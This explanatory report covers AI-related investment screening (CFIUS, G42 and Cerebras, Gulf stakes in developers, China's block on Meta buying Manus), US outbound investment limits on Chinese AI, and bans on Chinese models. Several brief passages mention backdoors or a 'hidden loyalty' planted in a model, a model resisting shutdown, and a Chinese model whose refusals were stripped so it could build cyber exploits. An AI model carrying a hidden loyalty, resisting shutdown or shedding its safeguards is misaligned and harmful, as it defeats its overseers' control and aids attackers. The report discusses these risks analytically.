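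Their argument had some basis in the rules, which do not cover a stake that carries no vote and no other rights. But taking away G42's vote did little about the main concern, that technology could be passed to China. That requires access to the technology, and a customer that buys most of a company's chips already has a good deal of access. A non-voting share may also gain a vote later. In its May 2026 prospectus, Cerebras describes a class of non-voting shares that can each be converted into a share with one vote.

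CFIUS continued its review after the companies changed the shares. Cerebras had to postpone its stock market listing and did not announce until 31 March 2025 that it had resolved "all open issues" with the Committee, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). The companies never disclosed whether CFIUS had accepted their argument about non-voting shares, and it is unclear whether the Committee attached conditions. In December 2025 Reuters reported that G42 no longer appeared among the investors in Cerebras's new listing documents, but Reuters could not find out why.

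Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee have alleged that politics influenced the clearance. They list it among several decisions favourable to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that followed an Emirati investment in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The timing is suggestive but does not show that the investment led to the clearance, and the allegation is hard to confirm or refute because CFIUS files are confidential.

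The commercial tie continued after the shareholding ended. In 2025 MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, provided 62 per cent of Cerebras's $510 million in revenue and G42 another 24 per cent, according to Quartr's summary of the company's filing. That was about $439 million in total from two customers in one emirate. Cerebras warned investors that losing business from either would hurt it. A threat to stop ordering would probably have influenced the company's managers more than the votes attached to a 5 per cent stake, but CFIUS reviews investments, not sales. Export controls cover the chips that Cerebras ships abroad but do not address its dependence on the buyers.

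### Gulf money in the model developers

Gulf investors have also bought directly into companies that train frontier models. MGX, an investment fund that G42 and the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala launched in 2024, owns stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. MGX is also a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project with Oracle and SoftBank, as Newsio (2025) reported.

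xAI has taken money from the most Gulf states. Fortune (2026) lists Qatar's and Oman's sovereign funds and a Saudi prince's holding company among its backers in December 2024. HUMAIN, an AI company that belongs to the Saudi sovereign fund's portfolio, invested $3 billion early in 2026 and described itself as a "significant" minority shareholder. When xAI merged with SpaceX soon afterwards, HUMAIN's holding turned into SpaceX shares. An investor that had bought part of a chatbot developer thus came to own part of a rocket company that works for the Pentagon.

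Anthropic was more reluctant at first. In 2024 CNBC reported that the company had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds, although Mubadala had already invested. In February 2026 MGX co-led an Anthropic funding round, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), and MGX then joined a later $65 billion round.

The first argument for accepting this money is that frontier AI is expensive and few investors can contribute billions of dollars to one round. A developer that turns the Gulf funds away may depend more on chip and cloud suppliers, whose contracts can give them direct leverage. A small stake without board rights gives an investor little influence over training. MGX also owns shares in three rival developers, so it would gain little by damaging one of them. Some supporters also argue that Gulf states that invest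 in American AI have less reason to build their systems on Chinese technology.

Critics reply that these funds answer to states, which may want more than profit. A fund overseen by a national security adviser might value early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities even if its staff could not change the model. A fund that invests in three competing developers could compare what each one tells it. The most serious worry is that developers may come to depend on these investors for their next funding round. A developer that needs another $10 billion in a year has a reason to please the investors likely to provide it. Even with no contract requiring it, the developer might agree to build data centres in their countries or avoid offending their governments.

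Stakes like these are stronger evidence of a risk to secrets and business decisions than of a hidden loyalty, judged by the test of reach, motive and concealment. A company's dependence on an investor for future funding can also lessen over time. Anthropic can now raise money on the stock market, so it has more alternatives to a Gulf fund than it had in February.

CFIUS publishes nothing about individual filings, so outsiders cannot tell from its records whether it reviewed any of these investments or set terms for them. Its country totals don't help because they combine all industries. In 2025 it counted 24 filings with investors from the UAE, seven with Saudi investors and one with Qatari investors. To judge whether CFIUS had jurisdiction, an outsider would need to know what rights each fund received, and companies raising money privately need not publish those terms.

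### Britain, the European Union and China

Other governments have drawn the boundaries of screening differently.

| | United States | United Kingdom | EU revision agreed in 2025 | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is subject to review | Foreign investors | Any buyer, including British ones | Investors from outside the EU | Foreign investors |
| Compulsory filing for AI | Only if the company meets a critical technology or state investor test | Above 25% of a company doing listed kinds of AI work | AI is in the minimum list that every state must screen | For control of companies with key technologies |
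| Who can prohibit a deal | The President | A minister | Each member state | The national planning commission's review office |
| What the public learns | Annual totals and presidential orders | Annual totals and summaries of final orders | Varies by state | One line in the Manus case |

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government and get approval before they acquire more than a quarter of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors. AI is one of these sectors, but it includes only companies that develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A general-purpose developer whose models find software flaws would probably meet the cyber security condition, while one that sells only a writing assistant might not meet any of them.

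The government has agreed to revise the list by adding water, giving semiconductors and critical minerals their own categories, and clarifying the rules on data infrastructure. These changes still needed secondary legislation in late September 2026, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. AI remains a mandatory sector.

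British officials reviewed 1,220 notifications in 2025–26 and called in about 54 (4.4 per cent) for closer scrutiny. They issued nine final orders and prohibited one deal, a sale of assets by the materials company Versarien to a Chinese-backed venture. British buyers were involved in 52 per cent of the cases called in, Chinese buyers in 30 per cent and American buyers in 23 per cent, with some overlap. British ministers could therefore examine a British billionaire's takeover of a British AI developer, whereas CFIUS could not examine an American billionaire's takeover of an American one. The Act also covers sales of assets, including intangible ones, so it could apply to a sale of model weights even if nobody bought the company.

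The EU's 2019 regulation lets member states consider a deal's effect on AI and exchange information about the deal, but each state decides whether to screen foreign investment at all. In December 2025, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on a replacement that would require every state to have a screening system covering a minimum set of sectors, including AI. The state where the investment takes place would still make the final decision. States would have 18 months to prepare after the regulation entered into force, so the requirement could hardly apply before the second half of 2027. Until then, the purchase of an AI developer may be subject to review in some member states but not in others.

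China used screening to stop the American company Meta from buying Manus, which makes an AI agent that can write apps, research markets and prepare budgets. Meta announced the acquisition in December 2025, at a price of $2 billion according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026). Manus had moved to Singapore, but its founders were Chinese. On 8 January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce announced an assessment of the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* (2026). Business Today (2026) reports that the assessment covered rules on technology exports, foreign investment and national security.

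On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. Its one-line decision gave no reasons. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls it probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under screening rules that took effect in 2021. Bloomberg reported that the deal had drawn criticism in China over technology leaking to the United States.

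By blocking Meta's acquisition of Manus, China extended its investment screening to a company headquartered abroad. Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, describes Manus as Chinese, while ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* describes it as based in Singapore with Chinese roots. If the Commission had accepted Singapore as the company's home, it would have had no foreign investment in China to prohibit. A founder who leaves China with a team and its code may therefore still need Beijing's approval to sell the company.

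The Commission's statement doesn't suggest that it feared Meta would make Manus unsafe. Keeping a valuable capability at home is a different aim from keeping out a dangerous owner, although American screening also serves the first aim when CFIUS stops technology from moving to China. Reversing a deal may also fail to reverse a transfer of knowledge, because engineers will still know a design even if an order returns the shares and code. Meta had said in December that the two teams were already "deeply integrated", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

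### What a review can detect

Screening is best at finding out what influence and access an investor would gain. CFIUS can demand the contracts and learn who will sit on the board and what technical information the investor will receive. It can also draw on classified intelligence about the investor's motives. In 2025 the Treasury set up an office of scientists and engineers to study the technology of companies under review. According to Kirkland & Ellis, this staff examines what a technology can do, how easily someone could transfer it, and what a foreign buyer would learn from access to it. These questions are useful for assessing the risk of model weight theft.

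Screening investors does not test how a model behaves. A reviewer can establish that a fund has no right to access a developer's training systems, which lowers the chance that the fund will plant a backdoor. But the review would not detect a backdoor that an employee had already planted, or misalignment that arose by accident in training, which has nothing to do with who bought the shares. CFIUS could ask a developer to let specialists inspect its model, but as the audit experiments showed, even specialists may miss a model's loyalty if they don't know whom it serves.

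The system does not cover American owners. Elon Musk is an American citizen, so his control of xAI does not make it a foreign person. If a group of American investors bought a developer in order to seize political power, CFIUS could not review the purchase unless a foreign investor joined them. This limit is a political choice, since the British law requires domestic buyers to notify the government too.

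Investment screening is harder to apply to companies founded abroad. DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese businesses with Chinese founders, and they gain no stake in an American firm when it downloads their models. CFIUS also has little power over "greenfield" investments, in which a foreigner starts a new company, though the White House said in the August 2026 strategy that it would work with Congress to monitor the riskiest of them.

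A clearance also reflects the facts at the time it is granted. CFIUS may clear a fund from a friendly state whose government later aligns itself with a rival. If the fund told the truth and kept to its terms, the clearance ordinarily still protects it. The developer may also have gone from making a modest chatbot to making a model that can break into computer networks, so the observer seat that CFIUS approved would now give access to much more dangerous information. Agreements can require the investor to seek approval before buying more shares or rights. They could also require a new assessment when the developer's models reach a set level of capability.

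### Whether mitigation terms could carry safety conditions

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can use mitigation agreements to address national security risks that arise from a transaction, which limits how far it could use them to make an AI developer safer in general. A requirement to test every model for whether it could help someone make biological weapons would be hard to justify as a condition of a passive 5 per cent investment, because the danger would be the same without the investor. The connection between the transaction and the risk would be much stronger if a foreign company were buying control and planned to close the developer's safety team.

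Some useful conditions would need only small changes to measures CFIUS already uses. It has restricted sensitive systems to authorised people, separated computer networks, limited communication between a company and its investor, and required independent audits and security officers acceptable to the government. An agreement with an AI developer might bar the investor's staff from accessing training systems and require a tamper-proof record of every change to the training data. It might also require the developer to report any request from the investor about how the model answers, and prevent the investor from dismissing the head of safety. These terms would make it harder for a foreign owner to plant a hidden loyalty in a model, and more likely that someone would notice an attempt.

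The product integrity category in CFIUS's published guidance could support such terms. Paul, Weiss report that in July 2026 CFIUS named eight kinds of risk it commonly finds, including product integrity, cybersecurity and technology transfer. A backdoor in a model that government agencies use would be a failure of product integrity in the ordinary sense. So would a model that resists shutdown because of a training error, but CFIUS would still have to explain how the foreign investment made the error more likely.

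Enforcement would be a weak point. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and its staff made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024. Covington attributes the fall to staff losses and competing duties. CFIUS reported four penalties for breaches of mitigation agreements for 2024 but disclosed no fines for 2025. A developer's training logs would also take more skill to inspect than a visitor list or a locked server room.

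Current policy also discourages lasting duties. In 2025 President Trump told the Committee to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" agreements and to prefer concrete steps that a company can finish by a certain date. Installing an access log fits this instruction, but checking every new model for signs of tampering doesn't, because that work continues for as long as the developer trains models.

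Secrecy would limit the benefit further, because customers and outside researchers would not know which safety conditions a developer had accepted or whether it had met them. A rival with only American shareholders would face no such conditions, even if it ran greater risks, and a developer could avoid them by refusing the foreign money. Officials who can set terms for a model's training in a confidential agreement could also ask for changes that serve the government of the day. Terms limited to access, record-keeping and independent audits would leave less room for this than terms about what the model may say.

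## Limits on investing in AI companies abroad

CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American companies. Since 2 January 2025, the Treasury has also run the Outbound Investment Security Program, which limits American investment in Chinese companies working on chips, quantum technology or AI. Lawyers sometimes call it "reverse CFIUS", but under this program the investor, rather than a committee, determines whether a deal is unrestricted, must be reported or is prohibited. Investors risk a penalty if they get this wrong.

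President Biden ordered the outbound investment programme in August 2023, and Congress put it into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Treasury proposed new regulations under the Act on 22 October 2026, with comments due by 7 December. According to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, the Act allows 450 days to issue the regulations, so the final rule is due by 13 March 2027. The 2025 rules apply in the meantime, and Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) notes that the new ones would not be retroactive.

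### Who has to comply

The rules apply to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. They also cover foreign funds and subsidiaries that an American controls. An American parent must report a subsidiary's deal as if it had made the deal itself, and must take all reasonable steps to stop one that the rules forbid. The programme's first penalty was for failing to report a subsidiary's deal. In April 2025 a Chinese fund put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The fund was a subsidiary of Amidi, LLC, the parent of the Californian start-up investor Plug and Play. Amidi did not report the purchase, and the Treasury fined it $200,000, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026).

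The rules also cover Americans who work for foreign investors. An American partner at a London fund, for example, must currently stay out of any decision to make an investment that would be forbidden to an American. Under the proposal, such executives would also have to personally notify the Treasury of any reportable deal they knowingly direct, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). Rhodium, a research firm that follows Chinese investment, expects this to make it more complicated for them to stay out of investment decisions.

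### Which foreign companies count

The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the rules now in force, cover a company that does one of the listed kinds of work and has its headquarters, main place of business or legal seat in China, Hong Kong or Macau. They also cover a company elsewhere that does such work if Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies together hold at least half of its equity, voting power or board votes. A holding company is also covered if covered firms account for more than half of its revenue, profit or spending.

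A company can escape these tests by moving. In 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark invested in Manus, whose sale to Meta was later blocked by China. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury struggled to justify its review of the investment because Manus had moved to Singapore. The proposal would close this gap by covering any company whose management a Chinese person can direct, through votes, a contract or other means. It would also treat a company as based where it does most of its business, regardless of its stated headquarters.

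The new test resembles CFIUS's definition of control, but CFIUS can demand contracts and share registers. A venture fund would have to ask a Singaporean start-up whether its Chinese founder, with perhaps 30 per cent of the votes, really chooses the managers, and would bear the risk if the answer was misleading.

The proposal also extends the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. It lists Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro too, but the Treasury believes the country does not fit that description today, according to *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026).

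### From compute thresholds to a flat ban

For AI, the current rules depend on what the Chinese company builds. Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions* lists the tests for a ban, shown in the first two rows below.

| AI system the company develops | Rules in force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Designed only for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, or intended for it | Banned | Banned |
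| Trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if mainly on biological sequence data | Banned | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations, or designed for some military or surveillance use, or intended for cyber security or the control of robots | Notify the Treasury | Banned |
| Any other | No duty | Banned |

The two higher thresholds have the same weaknesses as other compute triggers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, which made its developer famous at the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a third of the amount that would trigger the ban. If compute were the only test, an American fund could have bought a stake in DeepSeek by filing a notice.

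The Treasury now proposes to drop the thresholds and forbid investment in covered companies that develop any "super intelligence system", the Trump administration's term for all AI. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) calls this significantly more restrictive than the current regime. Rhodium Group attributes the change to a recognition that AI moves too fast for any one benchmark to identify the advanced models. It reads the new definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. If so, the proposed rule would have required Amidi to prevent the investment in Noematrix that Amidi failed to report.

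The programme limits an investment only if the company meets both an ownership test and a technology test. American investors may therefore fund a French developer that trains a model with 10^26 operations, or a Chinese textile mill that develops no listed technology. The proposal would broaden the ownership test and, for AI, remove most of the technology test. Many Chinese manufacturers of cars, phones and toys develop some software that runs on an AI model, so whether the limits applied to them would depend almost entirely on their nationality.

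Some chip investments would still only have to be reported, unless the company or an affiliate appears on a government list of concern, in which case the investment would be forbidden. The proposal adds the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies to those lists. The Treasury would also add biotechnology to the five fields that Congress named.

### Buying 3 per cent of a Chinese developer

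Suppose a fund organised in Delaware wants to pay $60 million for 3 per cent of a private model developer headquartered in Beijing. The developer has no military customers and appears on no government list. The fund is a US person, and the rules set no minimum percentage for a direct stake in a private company, so a 3 per cent stake is large enough to be covered. How the rules treat the investment then depends on the developer.

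| The developer | Rules in force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Its largest model took 10^22 operations and tutors schoolchildren | Free | Forbidden |
| Its largest model took 5 × 10^24 operations | Notify within 30 days of closing | Forbidden |
| Its largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| As in the row above, but it trades in Hong Kong and the fund buys ordinary shares there | Free | Free |
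| 5 × 10^24 operations; based in Singapore, with a Chinese founder who has 30 per cent of the votes and picks the managers | Free | Forbidden |

In the first three rows, the fund needs to know a number that only the developer can supply. Under the current rules, the fund is expected to make reasonable inquiries, which in practice means asking the developer and writing a promise into the contract. If the fund buys a forbidden stake anyway, the Treasury can make it sell. The maximum civil penalty under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act can be twice the value of the deal, which here would be $120 million.

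The fourth row exists because the rules exempt shares that trade on a stock exchange. The exemption lapses if the investor gets rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders (text of the regulation at CustomsMobile), so the fund could not also take a board seat. In December 2025 the Treasury confirmed that Americans may buy new shares of a class that already trades, so a listed Chinese developer such as Alibaba, which has shares on the New York Stock Exchange, can still raise money from them. The proposal would also exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

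Currently, an American may also commit up to $2 million to a foreign fund as a limited partner, an investor with no part in managing it, even if the fund later buys the Beijing stake. An American who commits more must get a binding promise that the fund will not use the money for such a purchase.

Accounts conflict on how the proposed rule would treat very small deals. Wiseman and Tang report that it would apply only above $50,000, while Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) reports that deals below that threshold would be exempt only from the duty to notify, not from the bans. A $20,000 angel investment in a Shenzhen start-up would therefore be exempt under the first account but could still be banned under the second.

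### What the limits are meant to stop

The 2023 order was aimed at the "intangible benefits" that come with American investment, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The order's examples include standing, managerial help, access to markets, networks of investors and skilled people, and easier access to further finance. Money alone is a weak reason for the programme, since China has plenty of it. A well-known venture firm can introduce a young company to its first foreign customers and to engineers it could not otherwise hire, and the firm's backing reassures later investors. Listed shares are exempt because a pension fund that buys Alibaba stock through a broker brings none of these benefits.

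Critics object that Chinese AI companies can replace American investors. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and trained the models that made it famous without American venture money. Other developers can turn to Chinese technology groups and state funds. Investment expertise can also remain in China after an American owner leaves. Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's largest venture firms, announced in 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese arm. That arm, now called HongShan, kept its staff and contacts and was an early backer of Moonshot AI.

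American investors once played a large part in funding Chinese AI companies. Weinstein and Luong (2023), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counted 401 investments in these companies between 2015 and 2021 that included an American investor, about 17 per cent of the total. Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37 per cent of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in that period. That figure includes money from Chinese and other investors in the same deals, so the American share was smaller.

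Most of the decline in American venture investment in China came before the U.S. limits. Investment by American venture firms there, in all industries, fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook data reported by Reuters. President Biden signed his order in August 2023, and the rules took effect more than a year later. China's crackdown on its technology companies and its slowing economy had already put investors off, although some may also have left because they expected the U.S. government to restrict investment.

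The US Treasury gives one figure for the period since then, about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months, or fewer than five a month for chips and AI combined. The low number could mean that the rules deterred investors, that few wanted to invest anyway, or that some did not report their investments. The Amidi case proves only that some investors do not report. The programme's small budget also makes compliance hard to police. Congress authorised up to $150 million, but the Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new civilian staff, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

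This evidence suggests the programme has had little effect on how much capital the leading Chinese developers can raise. It may matter more to small companies that want customers abroad, because an American backer's contacts are harder for them to replace. A European or Gulf investor could supply some of those contacts. For this reason, the COINS Act encourages American agencies to persuade allies to adopt similar limits. The European Union began considering its own programme in 2025. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners harder, because otherwise foreign firms could invest where American ones cannot.

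The Treasury's proposal would tighten limits on investment abroad while American export policy has loosened. BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce with Beijing, but the Treasury has a statutory deadline for its investment rule. The President can still exempt activities in the national interest, so a future trade deal could weaken the investment rule after it takes effect.

### What the rule does for safety

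Congress justified the limits by citing foreign adversaries' military modernisation, surveillance and human rights abuses. Whether an American may invest in a Chinese company does not depend on how carefully the company tests its models. The rule could still help safety indirectly if it slowed Chinese developers and American developers used the extra time for testing. But there is little evidence that it slows Chinese developers, and American developers also race against each other, so they might well use any extra time to build the next model.

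The rule also reduces Americans' access to Chinese companies. For example, an investor with a board seat can ask why the company skipped a test. But this influence is easy to exaggerate, since a venture fund that wants a return on its investment has little reason to ask for a slower release. A Chinese developer might also keep its most sensitive work from an American director because it feared leaks or because its government told it to.

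The loss of information is more serious. The Treasury learns from each notice which Chinese company is raising money, from whom, and what it is building. If the proposal takes effect, most legal private investment in Chinese AI will stop, and so will the notices. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to make biotechnology investments reportable at first, so that it could learn about the risks before banning any. In AI, the Treasury would give up that source of information just as Chinese models are nearing the frontier.

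A flat ban also gives a Chinese developer no reason to improve its safety practices, since one that publishes its safety tests and guards its weights would face the same ban as one that does neither. CFIUS can approve an investment with conditions, and the Treasury could similarly allow a small stake if the developer agreed to publish its test results or let outside auditors examine its models. Enforcing such terms in China would be difficult, since the investor's only real threat would be to sell. The President's power to grant exemptions might make this approach legally possible.

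Neither version of the rule restricts the use of Chinese models. An American bank may download Qwen and run it on its own computers, even though an American fund could not buy a private stake in a Hangzhou start-up that makes a homework tutor.

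## Restricting models by the developer's country

Some rules restrict products instead of investment, forbidding people to buy, supply or use something because of where its maker is based or who owns it. Governments developed such rules for telephone equipment and a video app before applying them to AI.

### Huawei and ZTE

In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from two Chinese makers, Huawei and ZTE, threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Section 889 of the defence act for fiscal 2019 bars federal agencies from buying the two companies' equipment and from contracting with firms that use it. The ban also covers their subsidiaries and affiliates, and any other maker that the Secretary of Defense reasonably believes the Chinese government owns or controls.

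Congress then paid carriers to remove what they had installed. It provided $1.9 billion in 2020 and over $3 billion more in the defence act passed at the end of 2024, a provision listed in Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). The programme has cost about $5 billion, and most of the money came twelve years after the warning.

Carriers could at least find the equipment, because each radio sits on a particular mast and has a serial number and a purchase record. The maker also continues to supply software updates and often maintenance, so the risk remains for as long as the carrier keeps the radio.

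### TikTok

In 2020 President Trump tried to use emergency economic powers to ban TikTok, the video app owned by China's ByteDance. Federal judges blocked the ban because the statute does not let a president restrict the exchange of "informational materials". In 2024 Congress passed a law that bars app stores and hosting companies from serving apps controlled by a foreign adversary. This includes any covered app whose owner is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or in which people from those countries hold at least 20 per cent. The law named TikTok and gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell it.

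In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened free speech. They found that it did not target any particular message, so it only had to serve an important public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. They held that the law met this test because it was meant to stop China from collecting sensitive data on 170 million American users. The government had also argued that China could covertly manipulate what users saw, but the Court did not rely on that argument and stressed that its ruling was narrow.

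The reasoning applies to a chatbot that a Chinese company runs on its own servers, because users send it their data, but it applies poorly to a downloaded model. A ban on private companies running such a model would need a different justification, probably the risk of manipulation or sabotage. The courts have also not settled whether publishing a model's weights counts as speech. A government needs much less justification to restrict only its own purchases.

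The President postponed enforcement several times, and in January 2026 ByteDance's American business moved into a joint venture in which ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just below the legal threshold. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX took 15 per cent each. MGX also holds shares in three American model developers. The venture uses a retrained copy of ByteDance's recommendation algorithm. The new owners therefore took over a system that ByteDance had designed, a problem that also arises with AI models.

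### Bans on Chinese AI

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, and governments reacted within weeks. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Australia and Taiwan barred the service from government systems, several South Korean ministries blocked it, and Texas and New York banned it from state devices. Most of these measures concerned the app and website. The Italian order did not affect Italian companies that ran DeepSeek's weights themselves.

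The most important American restriction so far is section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), it bars the Pentagon from acquiring or using AI from companies domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea or subject to foreign influence or control. It names DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer. Contractors may not use such AI in their work for the Pentagon, though the Secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research, evaluation and counterterrorism. Section 6604 gives similar instructions for the intelligence agencies. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the ban also covers companies on certain government lists.

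The law firm Freshfields points out that a contractor therefore has to examine both the origin of an AI system and the ownership of its developer. This is manageable when the contractor buys directly from the developer, but much harder when it buys, for example, accounting software that contains an unnamed model.

Congress has not extended the ban to the whole federal government. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would do so through a published list of foreign adversaries' AI, and in November 2026 House chairmen were still recommending a government-wide bar. Other proposals take different approaches:

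- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would create a public list of organisations that extract capabilities from American models, and authorise sanctions on them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in April 2026, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. It is closer to a rule about conduct than to one about nationality.
- A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).
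- Officials have discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Reuters story reprinted as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

The next defence bill could also include new restrictions. By mid-October 2026 it had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

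Zhipu, the Beijing company that develops the GLM models and is known abroad as Z.ai, has been on the Entity List since January 2025. The listing restricts what exporters may supply to Zhipu, such as advanced chips. It does not stop an American company from downloading GLM for its own use, although the Entity List is sometimes mistaken for a ban on Chinese models.

### The House investigation

The fullest official case for restricting Chinese models is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published on 20 November 2026. The chairmen wrote in April to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in July to the food delivery company DoorDash. All three supplied documents and briefed the committees. The committees also reviewed internal evaluation records, received classified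 briefings, and consulted cyber security executives and American frontier developers, which compete with the Chinese models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry covered the models' origin, training data and possible distillation, and whether American firms had an adequate domestic alternative.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Neither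 company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the base model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The parts of the House report that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not accuse Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor of breaking the law.

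The report's first two findings are that Chinese models are widely used but hard to track, and that firms choose them for price, customisation and near-frontier performance. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads from the leading public repository, and the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company can download a model once and serve millions of customers, while an automated test may download the same files every night. The committees call the three companies illustrative, not exhaustive, so the case studies show how firms use these models but not how many do.

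The third finding repeats the security agencies' accusation that Chinese developers copied American models through distillation on an industrial scale. It also cites a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories. If that is right, some of the American help to Chinese developers comes through ordinary sales.

The fourth finding is that Beijing uses open weights, state support and low prices to make other countries dependent. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. *Two Loops*,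 from the congressional commission on China (USCC), describes another motive, which is that open models let Chinese factories and logistics networks adopt AI cheaply and so generate data for improving the models. That benefit does not depend on American users, and a copy on Airbnb's servers sends no data back unless Airbnb chooses to share it.

DoorDash's evidence also weakens the claim about dependence. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately. A firm can also keep running a downloaded model if the developer changes the terms for later versions, though its copy could become outdated while no comparable American model is available at a similar price.

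The fifth finding is that the risks are growing. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits without human help. Someone had reduced its refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. The committees also found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and a separate military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on an isolated network. This shows that the Chinese military values these models, not that Airbnb's copy of Qwen is unsafe. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had also adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

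The report makes 12 recommendations under five headings: build an American alternative, find out which models are running, share threat information, punish illicit extraction, and set lasting rules with allies. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen would bar federal agencies and their contractors from using Chinese models in government work, with few exceptions, and would keep the models out of the riskiest tasks in critical infrastructure. Airbnb could keep using Qwen to answer its guests. The chairmen also want an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product.

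### The case for Chinese open-weight models

In a letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged that Chinese models can offer competitive ability, lower costs, more customisation and an alternative to a few proprietary suppliers. They argued for safeguards tailored to sensitive uses.

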